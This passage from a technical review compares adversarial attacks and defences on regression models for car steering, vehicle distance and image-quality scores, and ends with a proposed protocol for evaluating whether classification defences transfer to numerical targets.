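Against the classifiers, they used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest $L_2$ change that produces a chosen wrong label. For the regressor, they kept the term for the size of the change and replaced the term for the label with the squared error:

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2 - c\,\big(f(x+\delta) - y\big)^2$$

The constant $c$, which they set to 100, determines how much extra error justifies a larger change.

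An $L_2$ change of 0.82 was enough for every attack on the Epoch classifier to succeed, but the NVIDIA classifier required 121.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is more than half the greatest possible distance between two images of this size, which is about 222. The two classifiers therefore differed greatly in robustness, although they performed the same task on the same data.

On the Epoch regressor, the attack multiplied the squared error by 2.4 for the median image, by more than 20 for one image in ten and by 69 at most. However, the largest squared error under attack was only 0.014, or about 3 degrees. The model's average squared error in cross-validation was 0.03, or about 4 degrees, so the 100 attacked images must have been ones that it predicted unusually well. The image whose squared error grew 69-fold must have started with an error of about a third of a degree or less.

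The attacks on the classifier could turn a left into a right, a difference of at least 0.3 on the angle scale, while no attacked prediction from the regressor was more than 0.12 from the true angle. This doesn't show that the regressor was more robust, because the classification attack was designed to produce a particular wrong label, whereas the regression attack balanced a larger error against a smaller change to the image. Chernikova and colleagues tested no defences, so their experiment can't show whether a defence transfers.

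### Four defences for steering models

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, tested four defences against five attacks. They trained three steering models on Udacity images, with angles scaled from −1 to 1. The models were a version of Epoch, a version of Nvidia's DAVE-2, and VGG16, an image-classification network whose last layer they replaced with layers that output an angle. The models had root-mean-square errors of about 0.1, compared with 0.21 for always predicting zero.

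An attack counted as successful if it moved the prediction by more than 0.3 from its clean value. Deng and colleagues chose this threshold partly because a path drawn with an error of 0.3 clearly turned the wrong way, and partly because all five attacks began to succeed less often there. The second reason is unrelated to safe driving. An attack that moved the prediction by 0.29, almost three times the models' typical error, counted as a failure.

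The simplest attack, IT-FGSM, repeats FGSM to push the prediction towards a chosen value. Opt searches for a small perturbation that shifts the prediction by 0.3, and AdvGAN trains a second network to generate perturbations. The other two, Opt_uni and AdvGAN_uni, each create one perturbation and apply it to every image.

#### Attacks that need a boundary

Deng and colleagues left out the Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool, which looks for the nearest point where a classifier's label changes. They argued that such attacks depend on decision boundaries or softmax outputs and can't be adapted to regression.

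A regressor has no decision boundary of its own, but setting a tolerance for how far its prediction may move creates one. With a tolerance of 0.3, the boundary lies at the inputs where the prediction has moved by exactly 0.3. The Opt attack searches for such an input by replacing the wrong label in a classification attack with the number $f(x) + 0.3$. Chernikova and colleagues had adapted the Carlini–Wagner attack to steering angles a year earlier.

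#### Distillation without class probabilities

A steering model has no class probabilities to distil, so Deng and colleagues used the values in the network's last hidden layer instead. Their new model $g$ learns to match both the predictions of the original model $f$ and these hidden values:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\lambda\,\|z_i - z_i'\| + \|f(x_i) - g(x_i)\|\Big)$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the hidden values of the original and new models for image $i$, and $\lambda$ sets how much they matter.

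With $\lambda = 0.1$, IT-FGSM's success rate on Epoch fell from about 60% to about 10%. Opt also succeeded less often, but the other three attacks remained effective. Deng and colleagues explain that distillation smooths the model's gradients, which hampers attacks that follow those gradients for each image.

Distilled classifiers had a similar weakness, but in their case it came from the softmax layer, which the steering models lack. The steering version of distillation is best seen as a new defence, so its results are weak evidence of whether the original would transfer.

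#### Retraining on attacked images

For adversarial training, Deng and colleagues added images from one attack to the training data and retrained the model. The table shows success rates before and after retraining on IT-FGSM images.

| Model | IT-FGSM | Other four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch | 59.2% → 39.3% | 91.2–99.9% → 95.2–100% |
| Nvidia | 31.8% → 12.0% | 96.4–99.9% → 94.7–100% |
| VGG16 | 16.2% → 5.8% | 95.8–99.9% → 97.3–99.9% |

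Retraining on images from the other attacks worked no better. Across all 15 retrained models, every attack except IT-FGSM still succeeded at least 89.5% of the time. AdvGAN succeeded 99.8% of the time against the Epoch model retrained on AdvGAN images. Retraining hardly changed the error on clean images, but it protected only against IT-FGSM, the weakest attack.

This is weak evidence against adversarial training for regression, because the model was trained on a fixed set of attacked images. A model can learn to handle those images and still be vulnerable to new ones. Min-max training instead generates new attacked images against the current model at every step.

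The attacks also had different limits. AdvGAN could change each pixel by up to 0.3, or 30% of the range if pixel values run from 0 to 1, while IT-FGSM used five steps with a control parameter of 0.01. The success rates therefore reflect both the attack method and how much it could change the image.

#### Detecting attacks instead of resisting them

Feature squeezing needed little adaptation. Deng and colleagues flagged an image as attacked if squeezing it changed the predicted angle by more than a threshold. At a threshold of 0.05, they flagged 78% of attacked images and 5% of clean ones. At 0.01, they flagged almost every attacked image, but also 40% of clean ones.

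A false-alarm rate of 5% is high for a car, because at 20 images a second it would mean one false alarm per second on average. The threshold must also allow for the change that squeezing itself causes, since slightly blurring a road scene usually changes the predicted steering angle slightly, whereas a classifier's label would often stay the same.

The attacks weren't designed to evade the detector. Deng and colleagues knew of a way to evade feature squeezing but didn't test it because it took 20 to 30 seconds per image on MNIST, which is too slow to use against a moving car. That time limit doesn't apply to universal perturbations, which an attacker can prepare in advance.

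Another defence monitored the car's computer for unusual activity. IT-FGSM and Opt raised GPU memory use by about 10% to 50%, while the universal attacks caused almost no unusual activity. This method would work equally well for a classifier because it doesn't use the model's output, but it can detect only attacks that run on the car's own computer.

#### Attacks copied from another model

Perturbations made for one steering model worked on another only 4% of the time on average. Deng and colleagues note that this contradicts findings for classifiers, where such attacks often succeed. They suggest that regressors may differ in how they fit the data.

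The success criterion may also have contributed to this result. Opt is designed to shift the prediction by exactly 0.3, so a perturbation that shifts another model's prediction by 0.2 counts as a failure. The size of the deviations would show whether the attacks had little effect or only shifted the prediction too little to count.

### Newer results from driving

*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kinds of defence to a regressor and a detector. The regressor, part of Comma.ai's driver-assistance system OpenPilot, predicted the distance to the vehicle ahead. The detector, YOLOv8, detected stop signs.

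The table shows the average error in predicted distance, measured from the prediction on the clean image. A positive error means the predicted distance was too large. The last column shows a detection score, where 100% is perfect.

| Defence | Auto-PGD, 0–20 m | Auto-PGD, 60–80 m | Random noise, 60–80 m | Stop signs, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 m | 8.49 m | 0.14 m | 72.7% |
| Median blurring | 25.57 m | 2.20 m | −1.89 m | 85.5% |
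| Fewer colour levels | 28.87 m | 0.94 m | −2.57 m | 74.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 5.04 m | −21.25 m | −24.18 m | 75.6% |
| Training on mixed attacks | 5.84 m | 1.47 m | −43.04 m | 88.6% |
| Diffusion model | 4.98 m | −3.77 m | −5.27 m | 97.8% |

Random resizing changes the right answer. With this defence, the average errors under Auto-PGD in the four distance ranges, from nearest to farthest, were 5.0, −0.2, −11.6 and −21.3 metres. Under random noise, which hardly affected the undefended model, they were 4.5, −0.2, −11.4 and −24.2 metres. The errors were similar with and without an attack, so resizing removed most of the attack's effect but introduced an error of its own.

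The model overestimates the distance to near vehicles and underestimates the distance to far ones, as if the defence pulled every prediction towards about 30 metres. This resembles a regression line that a defence has flattened too much. Chen and colleagues attribute the long-range errors to lost detail, since a distant vehicle covers few pixels. Resizing also changes a vehicle's apparent size, which is a clue to its distance. Resizing does not change whether a sign is a stop sign, and the same defence lowered the detection score by less than 2 points at worst.

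The largest error in the table, −43.04 metres, is harder to explain. Chen and colleagues conclude from it that training on mixed attacks sacrifices accuracy at long range for robustness at short range. But the same model was wrong by less than 1.5 metres on average at that range under all three stronger attacks, so distance alone can't be the reason.

All these figures are signed averages, so errors of +20 metres on one image and −20 on another average to zero. Chen and colleagues also appear to have made the attacked images in advance, against the undefended models, so an attacker who adapted to a defence could do more damage. Auto-PGD, normally the stronger attack, left the stop-sign score at 95%, compared with 73% for FGSM, which suggests it didn't work properly on the detector. The two tasks therefore didn't face attacks of similar strength.

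#### A large improvement in a useless model

*Enhancing Accuracy and Robustness of Steering Angle Prediction with Attention Mechanism* (Nadella, Barua and colleagues, 2022) uses a component from image classification networks that helps a model focus on the relevant parts of a picture. On one steering model, it cut the mean squared error under PGD by 46%, from 4.763 to 2.581, at the smaller of two attack sizes.

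The angles are in radians, so the typical error fell from about 125 degrees to about 92, both too large to steer a car. FGSM at the same nominal size caused a typical error of only about 26 degrees, so testing with FGSM alone would have made both versions look far more robust than they were.

*UniAda* (2026) also found that FGSM was the weakest of the attacks it compared on driving systems. Its own attack, which applies the same perturbation to many images, caused an average steering error of 25.6 degrees in one simulated system. Withstanding FGSM alone is therefore weak evidence that a defence is robust.

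#### Errors that build up

A steering error on one image also affects the next image, because the car has moved. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) therefore attacked two driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, while the systems drove a simulated route. They measured a driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for each offence. For example, a car that finishes the route but hits a pedestrian (0.5) and runs a red light (0.7) scores 35 out of 100.

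The attacks reduced the driving score by up to 99%, even though the attackers had no access to the models and changed only the camera images. Attacking only some of the images was enough to cause serious failures. A tolerance for a single steering angle can't account for this, since a small error that lasts for several seconds may be worse than a large one in a single image.

One defence is a detector that compares views from three cameras and from successive moments, then labels them as normal or as one of three known attacks. This turns the defence into a classification problem, so the detector doesn't have to recover the right steering angle. The car still needs a safe response to an alarm, such as stopping.

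Researchers have also begun to design adversarial training for complete driving systems. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) does this, but it defines an adversarial example by $f(x') \neq y$, as in classification. Continuous driving actions rarely match their targets exactly, so almost every clean prediction also meets this definition.

### Purifying an image whose quality is the target

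Image-quality models predict the score that people would give a picture. Developers use them to compare compression and enhancement software, and some search engines use them to rank images, so people have a motive to raise a picture's score without improving the picture. In *Guardians of Image Quality*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2024) tested 25 defences against 14 attacks on seven "no-reference" image-quality models, which score a picture without comparing it with an undamaged original.

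The benchmark uses two main measures. The score shift is the average difference between the model's score for the attacked image with the defence and its score for the clean image without it, as a percentage of the model's range. The rank correlation measures how closely the model's ordering of images matches people's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The table gives results for attackers who ignore the defence and for adaptive attackers, who include it in their gradient calculations.

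| Defence | Rank correlation, clean images | Score shift, attacker ignores defence | Score shift, attacker adapts | Rank correlation, attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.748 | 60.3% | – | – |
| Flip | 0.768 | 9.8% | 88.3% | 0.356 |
| DiffJPEG compression | 0.729 | 11.9% | 32.4% | 0.651 |
| Random noise | 0.707 | 16.8% | 55.7% | 0.567 |
| Resize | 0.688 | 14.1% | 81.1% | 0.241 |
| Rotate | 0.667 | 10.7% | 19.2% | 0.502 |
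| Gaussian blur | 0.569 | 18.3% | 49.2% | 0.278 |
| DiffPure | 0.566 | 17.5% | 27.6% | 0.466 |

The first column of figures shows whether each transformation preserves the correct answer. Flipping does, since a mirrored photograph has the same quality as the original. Blurring reduces the quality that the model is supposed to measure, and rank correlation on clean images falls from 0.748 to 0.569.

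Preserving the right answer isn't enough to make flipping a reliable defence. Flipping disrupts a perturbation made for the unflipped image, but an attacker who knows about it can make one that works after flipping, which raises the score shift from 9.8% to 88.3%. Random transformations such as rotation are harder to prepare for, and an attacker who knew about them shifted the score by only 19.2%.

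DiffPure held up comparatively well against adaptive attackers, with the shift rising from 17.5% to 27.6%, but it had the lowest clean correlation of the 17 purification methods. *Adversarial purification for no-reference image-quality metrics* notes that DiffPure blurs images and that quality models penalise blur. A diffusion model can also cause the opposite error by making a poor photograph look more normal. This helps a classifier if the subject becomes easier to recognise, but it removes defects that a quality model should count.

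DiffJPEG, a differentiable version of JPEG compression, had the best rank correlation under adaptive attack and only slightly reduced performance on clean images. Attacks still shifted the predicted quality score by almost a third of its range on average. The results varied greatly between attacks and quality models, so small differences in the table mean little.

Rank correlation can also fail to reveal an attack. If an attack adds 20 points to every image's score, the order stays the same, so the correlation doesn't change. In the benchmark, every image is attacked, but a developer who wants to win a comparison would attack only their own images, and an extra 20 points could move them from last place to first.

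The latest published version, by Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2025), covers 30 defences and nine quality models. Moscow State University's public leaderboard (MSU, 2024) shows purification results only for attackers who ignore the defence. Someone choosing a method from it would not see that flipping fails once the attacker adapts.

#### Resizing and adversarial training at equal cost

Defences are easier to compare when they perform equally well on clean images. In *Increasing the Robustness of Image Quality Assessment Models Through Adversarial Training*, Chistyakova, Antsiferova and colleagues (2024) adjusted a resizing defence until its rank correlation on clean images (0.910) almost matched that of their adversarially trained model (0.913). They then measured robustness as the average logarithm of the ratio of the largest possible score change to the actual change, so higher values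 mean greater robustness.

Under ten steps of PGD, the undefended model scored 0.353, the adversarially trained model 0.587 and the model with resizing 0.833. When the attacker took the resizing into account, the score with resizing fell to 0.250, below that of the undefended model. The adversarially trained model stayed at 0.587 because adversarial training changes the model's weights, which an ordinary white-box attack already uses.

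### The right score for an attacked image

Adversarial training also needs a correct answer for each attacked image. A photograph that people scored at 60 may deserve only 57 after an attack adds noise. Training on the old score teaches the model to ignore visible damage. People can't practically score every attacked image, because new ones are created throughout training.

Chistyakova and colleagues tried three ways to estimate the new score. The simplest gives every attacked image the lowest score in the dataset, and another subtracts a fixed percentage of the range. The third compares the attacked image with the original using a similarity measure such as SSIM, which is 1 for identical images, and reduces the score accordingly:

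$$y' = y - (1 - \mathrm{SSIM})\,y$$

With a similarity of 0.95, a score of 60 becomes 57.

The comparison of training variants used LinearityIQA, an image-quality model with a clean rank correlation of 0.931 before any defence. The robustness figures below measure how much training reduced the effect of an attack, summed over several attack sizes, so higher is better. LPIPS is another similarity measure, computed by a neural network.

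| Training images and scores | Rank correlation, clean images | Robustness, FGSM | Robustness, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked only, old scores | 0.837 | 1.106 | 0.542 |
| Clean and attacked, old scores | 0.920 | 1.257 | 0.569 |
| Clean and attacked, 5% lower | 0.922 | 1.482 | 0.596 |
| Clean and attacked, LPIPS penalty | 0.924 | 2.092 | 0.516 |

Adding clean images recovered most of the lost accuracy before any scores were relabelled. Relabelling then helped a great deal against FGSM but had little effect against the stronger PGD attack, and the LPIPS penalty made the model slightly less robust to PGD.

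Gushchin and colleagues tested six versions of this training in their benchmark, combining two penalties with three attack sizes. The SSIM penalty with the smallest attack, 2/255, worked best. Training with larger attacks generally made the models less robust, so a defender can't simply train against the largest attack they expect.

#### Ranking instead of relabelling

Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2026), in *BiRQA*, object to relabelling because the penalty has to be adjusted for each dataset's scoring scale, and because an attack may also fool the similarity measure that sets the penalty. They propose using clean images as "anchors" instead.

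Suppose people scored an image at 6.2 out of 10, and the training batch also contains clean images scored 6.0 and 6.4. After an attack on the first image, training penalises the model only if it predicts a higher score for the attacked image than for the 6.4 image, or a lower score than for the 6.0 image, so the attacked image doesn't need an exact score.

They prove that this limits the error within the batch:

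$$\text{largest error} \;\le\; \varepsilon + \eta + R\delta$$

In this formula, $\varepsilon$ is the largest error on the anchors, $\eta$ is the largest gap between an image's score and its nearest anchors, $R$ is the range of scores and $\delta$ is the largest remaining ranking violation as a share of that range. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.25$, $R = 10$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the error is at most 0.45 points.

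The bound applies only to the perturbations used in that batch, so it isn't a certificate against every permitted attack. It also measures error from the original score, so if an attack lowers the true quality from 6.2 to 5.9, the method still pushes the prediction towards 6.0 or more. The method therefore tolerates small changes in quality without estimating them.

The next table compares the methods on three full-reference models, which score a damaged image by comparing it with the original. Each cell shows rank correlation on clean images, then under AutoAttack with pixel changes of up to 8/255.

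| Model | No defence | Plain adversarial training | With relabelling | With anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.893 → 0.239 | 0.858 → 0.266 | 0.852 → 0.481 | 0.860 → 0.532 |
| TOPIQ | 0.938 → 0.269 | 0.879 → 0.314 | 0.892 → 0.552 | 0.911 → 0.576 |
| BiRQA | 0.954 → 0.350 | 0.902 → 0.357 | 0.907 → 0.560 | 0.941 → 0.597 |

Adversarial training taken unchanged from classification reduced correlation on clean inputs by 0.035 to 0.059 and raised correlation under attack by no more than 0.045. The two adapted methods raised correlation under attack by more than 0.2 on every model. This is some of the clearest evidence that a classification defence may need changes to suit a numerical target.

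However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of relabelling, because the method of Chistyakova and colleagues also mixes clean images into training, and anchors are clean images too. In the LinearityIQA experiment, the clean images affected clean correlation more than the new scores did.

#### Reducing sensitivity directly

Penalising a model's sensitivity avoids the problem of scoring attacked images, because training doesn't need them. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No-Reference Image Quality Models* (2024) penalises the sum of the absolute gradients of the predicted score with respect to the image's pixels, and reports smaller score changes under attack on four quality models. Unlike Nguyen and Raff's penalty on the gradient of the loss, this penalty can be nonzero when the prediction matches its target.

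Chistyakova and colleagues compared this penalty with their own adversarial training and found that the adversarially trained models were more robust. Still, the idea behind the penalty transferred successfully from classification, with one change to suit a numerical output.

### Quality classes and median scores

Gushchin and colleagues also compared randomized smoothing by majority vote with median smoothing. For the vote, they divided each quality model's score range into ten classes and added one class at each end for scores outside that range.

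Some versions of both methods denoise each noisy copy of the image before scoring it. DensePure does this with several steps of a diffusion model. The score shift in this table is relative to the clean image's defended score, so it isn't comparable with the shift in the purification results.

| Method | Output | Score shift | Rank correlation, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | Class | 2.5% | 0.63 → 0.59 |
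| Median smoothing | Number | 10.2% | 0.67 → 0.64 |
| Randomized smoothing with denoising | Class | 11.3% | 0.78 → 0.59 |
| Median smoothing with denoising | Number | 12.6% | 0.79 → 0.75 |
| DensePure | Class | 0.97% | 0.78 → 0.76 |

The class-based methods look better than median smoothing when measured by score shift, with a fourfold difference without denoising. Part of this difference may arise because a score can move by almost a tenth of the range without changing class. Median smoothing has the higher rank correlation in both matched pairs, and with denoising the correlations under attack are 0.75 for median smoothing and 0.59 for the class-based method.

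DensePure did best on score shift and about as well as denoised median smoothing on rank correlation. Since it uses a different denoiser, its advantage may have nothing to do with classes. Gushchin and colleagues used only ten images for each attack because smoothing is slow, and the results varied widely, so all of these rankings are uncertain.

The certificates also cover different things. The class-based methods guaranteed that the class would stay the same within an $L_2$ radius of about 0.19, but gave no answer for 5% to 10% of images. Median smoothing always gave an answer and guaranteed that the score would move by at most about 1.3% of its range within a fixed radius. The observed shifts of 10% to 13% don't contradict this guarantee, because the attacks could change images by more than that radius.

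A radius of 0.19 is tiny for images of 512 by 384 pixels. Spread evenly over all the colour values, it allows each to change by at most 0.06 of a brightness level on the 0–255 scale, while the attacks in adversarial training changed values by 2 to 8 levels. *Stochastic BIQA* (Shumitskaya, Pautov and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a version of median smoothing for image-quality scores.

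## How to evaluate a defence so that results can be compared across tasks

In the image-quality experiments, dividing the scores into classes looked better than median smoothing on one measure and worse on another. Classification papers mostly avoid such disagreements by using one measure, robust accuracy. Regression papers use many measures, and the best defence on one can be the worst on another.

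### What each summary measure hides

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every permitted perturbation. Both ordinary mistakes and those an attacker causes lower this figure. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore also report the attack success rate, which is measured only on inputs that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack.

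Suppose one classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly, and an attack changes 45 of those labels. A second classifier labels 50 correctly, and the attack changes 10 of those. The first has higher robust accuracy (45% versus 40%), but the attack succeeds against it more often (on 50% of correctly labelled images versus 20%).

For a regressor, the closest equivalent to robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs on which the error stays within a tolerance. Suppose we attack two defended regressors on the same ten inputs. Defence A has an error of 0.25 on every input, while defence B has an error of 0.05 on nine inputs and 2.0 on the other.

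| Measure of error under attack | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases beyond a tolerance of 0.3 | 0% | 10% |
| Share of cases beyond a tolerance of 0.2 | 100% | 10% |
| Median error | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Mean error | 0.25 | 0.245 |
| Root mean squared error | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 90th percentile | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 95th percentile | 0.25 | 2.0 |

Lowering the tolerance from 0.3 to 0.2 changes A from the better defence to the worse one, although the errors are the same. The share of errors beyond a tolerance also does not show how large B's one failure is.

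The size of the largest errors doesn't affect the median, but it strongly affects the root mean squared error. The single error of 2.0 accounts for 99% of B's total squared error. Peng and Yang define adversarial error for any power $q$, and raising $q$ gives large errors more weight. A and B are almost equal at $q = 1$, which gives the mean error, but A is clearly better at $q = 2$.

Upper quantiles show how bad the worst cases are, but they can miss failures that are slightly rarer than the chosen level. For example, B's 90th percentile is only 0.05, but its 95th is 2.0. High quantiles also need many test cases, because with only ten inputs, the 95th percentile depends on one of them.

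Whether A or B is better depends on the use. If an error above 1 makes a car leave the road, A is better. If a user needs estimates within 0.2 and can tolerate an occasional large error, B is better.

The increase over clean error isolates the effect of the attack but favours models that already had high error. If one model's error rises from 0.24 to 0.25 and another's from 0.05 to 0.10, the second has the larger increase but the lower error both before and after the attack.

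Dividing errors by the output range removes the unit but makes the result depend on the largest and smallest targets. If house prices run from £200,000 to £700,000, an error of £20,000 is 4% of the range. If one house worth £10.2 million is added, the same error is 0.2% of the range.

Rank correlation, which the image-quality benchmark uses, does not detect errors that leave the order unchanged. A could overestimate every value and still score a perfect 1, provided the order stayed the same.

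Even measures based on the same squared errors can make an attack look more or less serious. Legashev and colleagues attacked a linear model that predicts signal loss in a wireless network. The mean squared error rose by 33%, from 38.5 to 51.4, so the root mean squared error rose by 16%, from 6.2 to 7.2 decibels. $R^2$, which is one minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the target, fell by only 10%, from 0.80 to 0.72.

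### A protocol for one task

#### Set the reference value and tolerance first

The evaluator should choose both before running any attack, based on how people will use the prediction. For a steering model, the tolerance could be the largest deviation that keeps the car in its lane. An evaluator who chooses it after seeing the results could, even by accident, pick the value that makes a favoured defence look best.

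Papers need to state the reference value because readers can't infer it from the name of a measure. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce and colleagues try to push predictions towards twice the average target and report the root mean squared distance from that goal, so a lower figure means a more successful attack, the reverse of the usual meaning.

A model with several numerical outputs needs a tolerance for each, because an average over all outputs could hide a dangerous error in one. Choi (2025), in *Does Knowing More Make You Easier to Trick?*, points out that an attack on one output may also move another, and that nobody knows how robust multi-output regressors are compared with separate single-output ones.

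#### Report curves over attack size and tolerance

Testing at a single attack size and tolerance can reverse the ranking of two models. In the earlier example, the true value is $10x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1. The table compares the perfect model, which has slope 10, with a flattened one that has slope 5 and passes through the same midpoint. It shows the share of evenly spread inputs on which an attacker can push the error beyond the tolerance.

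| Attack size | Tolerance 2, slope 10 | Tolerance 2, slope 5 | Tolerance 3.5, slope 10 | Tolerance 3.5, slope 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 80% | 0% | 20% |

Of the combinations in the table, the flattened model does better than the perfect model only at an attack size of 0.3 and a tolerance of 2. Reporting only that combination would make flattening look like the better choice.

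For each attack size, the evaluator can plot the share of failures against the tolerance. This curve also gives most of the other measures. The median error is the tolerance that half the errors exceed, and the mean error is the area under the curve. For B, the area is $0.05 \times 100\% + 1.95 \times 10\% = 0.245$.

Drawing the curve requires the largest error the attacker can cause on each input, so the attack must continue after the error passes a threshold. The attack in *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* ends early when the squared error or the correlation reaches a preset limit. Its final error therefore depends partly on that limit and may be well below the worst case.

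#### Include clean error and a constant prediction

A defence may reduce accuracy on clean data, and readers can judge how much only if they see the clean error of an undefended model with the same architecture and training data. *VanillaBench* (2026) criticises RobustBench for leaving out such baselines and finds that robust classifiers are still substantially less accurate on clean images, especially on CIFAR-100. The RobustBench model list includes one ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, but most robust entries use other architectures.

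A constant prediction is a useful second baseline because no attack can change it. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point with a classifier that always returns the same label, with a fixed probability of 0.75. Randomized smoothing would certify every input, but the labels would mostly be wrong.

The best constant prediction depends on the error measure. For squared error, it is the mean of the targets; for mean absolute error, the median; and for the largest error, the midpoint of the range. For a tolerance $\tau$, it is the centre of the interval of width $2\tau$ that contains the most targets. If a defended model has a larger error under attack than the appropriate constant, users who expect such attacks would do better with the constant.

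Comparing each model with a constant prediction gives a rough common scale for classification and regression. Suppose that always predicting the same angle gives an error of 10 degrees, the undefended regressor has an error of 4 degrees on clean inputs, and the defended one has an error of 7 degrees under attack. The undefended model improves on the constant by 6 degrees and the defended model by 3, so the defended model keeps half of the improvement. A defended classifier also keeps half if always predicting the most common label is right 50% of the time, the undefended model is right 90% of the time on clean inputs, and the defended one is right 70% of the time under attack.

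Results on this scale still depend on the error measure. Squaring the three angular errors raises the regressor's figure from 50% to 61%. The 10% fall in $R^2$ in the wireless example comes from the same calculation with squared errors, and means that the attacked model kept 90% of its original advantage over predicting the average.

#### Estimate the unavoidable error

Without an estimate of the unavoidable error under attack, a defence can look weak when no defence could do much better. If the true function is known, as in a simulation, the evaluator can calculate this error exactly. With real data, pairs of similar inputs give a lower limit on the worst-case error. If two test inputs differ by no more than twice the attack size, an attacker can change both into the input halfway between them, provided it is a valid input. The model then makes the same prediction for both, so if they describe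 houses worth £400,000 and £420,000, it is wrong by at least £10,000 about one of them.

The evaluator can use the same check for classification, because a classifier must be wrong about one of the two inputs if their true labels differ. Noise in the recorded targets can make the estimate too high. Two large images are rarely close enough to form a pair, and finding no pairs doesn't prove that the unavoidable error is zero.

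#### Attack in both directions and adapt to the defence

To avoid the zero-residual problem in a model with one output, the evaluator should run separate attacks to raise and lower the prediction, each from several random starts, and keep the largest error for each input.

Taking the worst result for each input matters when attacks succeed on different inputs. Suppose one attack causes errors of 3 and 1 on two images, while another causes errors of 1 and 3. Each attack causes an average error of 2, but an attacker who can choose between them for each image causes an average error of 3. Croce and colleagues cite a critique that faulted an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for averaging over attacks instead of taking the worst case.

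Weak attacks can also rank defences in the wrong order. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested 49 published networks with AutoAttack, their combination of four attacks. All but one had lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and 13 were lower by more than 10 percentage points. One CIFAR-10 defence had a reported robust accuracy of 66.9%, compared with 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, the figures were 26.9% and 44.0%.

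If an attack that doesn't use gradients does more damage than one that does, this suggests that the defence has made the gradients uninformative. One network had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5%, mainly through Square Attack, a random search that needs only the model's outputs. When Croce and colleagues ran this search with 30 restarts, the figure fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now warns the user if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the gradient attacks. A regression evaluation could give a similar warning if random search finds larger errors than gradient attacks do.

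Adaptive attacks must include every step of the defence. For defences that add random noise, for example, Croce and Hein average the gradient over 20 runs before each attack step. *AttackBench* (Cinà, 2025) recommends testing new defences with attacks other than the usual ones, because the usual attacks can make a defence look more robust than it is.

#### Tune each defence separately for each task

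A defence setting that works well for classification may be far from the best for regression. Nguyen and Raff's best gradient penalty on the malware data was 29 times the usual strength, and Zhang and colleagues' theory gives different amounts of smoothing for the two tasks. If a regression test copied the classification setting, its result would reflect the choice of setting as much as the defence itself.

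The evaluator should tune each defence on validation data, try the same number of settings for each, and choose the best setting by the measure the final test will use. Model size and extra training data also need to match across defences. RobustBench marks entries that used extra data because such data clearly improves both clean and robust accuracy.

### A direct test of transfer

An experiment can better isolate the effect of predicting a number by turning one continuous target into labels and keeping everything else the same. Comparing a digit classifier with a house-price regressor can't isolate this effect, since the inputs, networks and attack sizes all differ.

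The rotation angle of a handwritten digit is a good target to start with, because the experimenter chooses each rotation and small changes to the pixels don't alter the angle. However, people's handwriting already slants by different amounts, which adds some noise.

1. Rotate the images by angles spread evenly from −60 to 60 degrees. Keep the angle as the regression target, and also divide it into 3, 6 and 12 equal bins.
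2. Train a separate network for each version, with the same backbone and training images. Change only the last layer and the loss. A shared network could pass robustness from one task to the other.
3. Apply the same defences with the same perturbation set, and tune them separately for each version.
4. Score every model both as a classifier and as a regressor. A predicted angle falls into one of the bins, which gives a label. A classifier's bin probabilities give an angle, the average of the bin midpoints weighted by probability.
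5. Adapt the attack to the score. To test labels, try to push the prediction into another bin. To test angles, push it as far as possible in each direction.
6. Repeat the training from several random starting weights, then rank the defences under each score.

Scoring each model by both label and angle helps to explain why rankings disagree. If the classifiers' ranking changes when we score them by angle instead of label, the difference comes from the measure. If classifiers and regressors have different rankings even when we score both by angle, the difference comes from training.

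#### Why one bin width is not enough

Suppose a regressor predicts angles perfectly on clean images, and an attack can move its prediction by up to 2 degrees either way. A defence reduces this to 1 degree. If we ignore the two ends of the range, robust accuracy after binning is the share of angles that are farther from the nearest bin edge than the attack can move the prediction.

| Bin width | Robust accuracy without the defence | Robust accuracy with the defence |
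|---|---|---|
| 40° | 90% | 95% |
| 20° | 80% | 90% |
| 10° | 60% | 80% |
| 4° | 0% | 50% |

The defence halves the numerical error in every row, but its apparent benefit ranges from 5 to 50 percentage points. With wide bins, random variation could therefore hide small differences between defences. Wide bins also resemble ordinary classification more closely, because most inputs are far from a bin edge, while narrow bins require almost as much precision as predicting the original angle.

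#### What would count as transfer

Kendall's tau is one way to compare two rankings of defences. It is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. Six defences form 15 pairs, so if 13 pairs agree and two don't, tau is $(13 - 2)/15 = 0.73$.

Random variation can change the order of two similar defences, so the evaluator also needs to know how well the rankings from repeated runs of the same task agree. A second classification dataset would help show whether the numerical output causes the rankings for labels and angles to differ. If the rankings on the two classification datasets differ just as much, the numerical output is probably not the cause.

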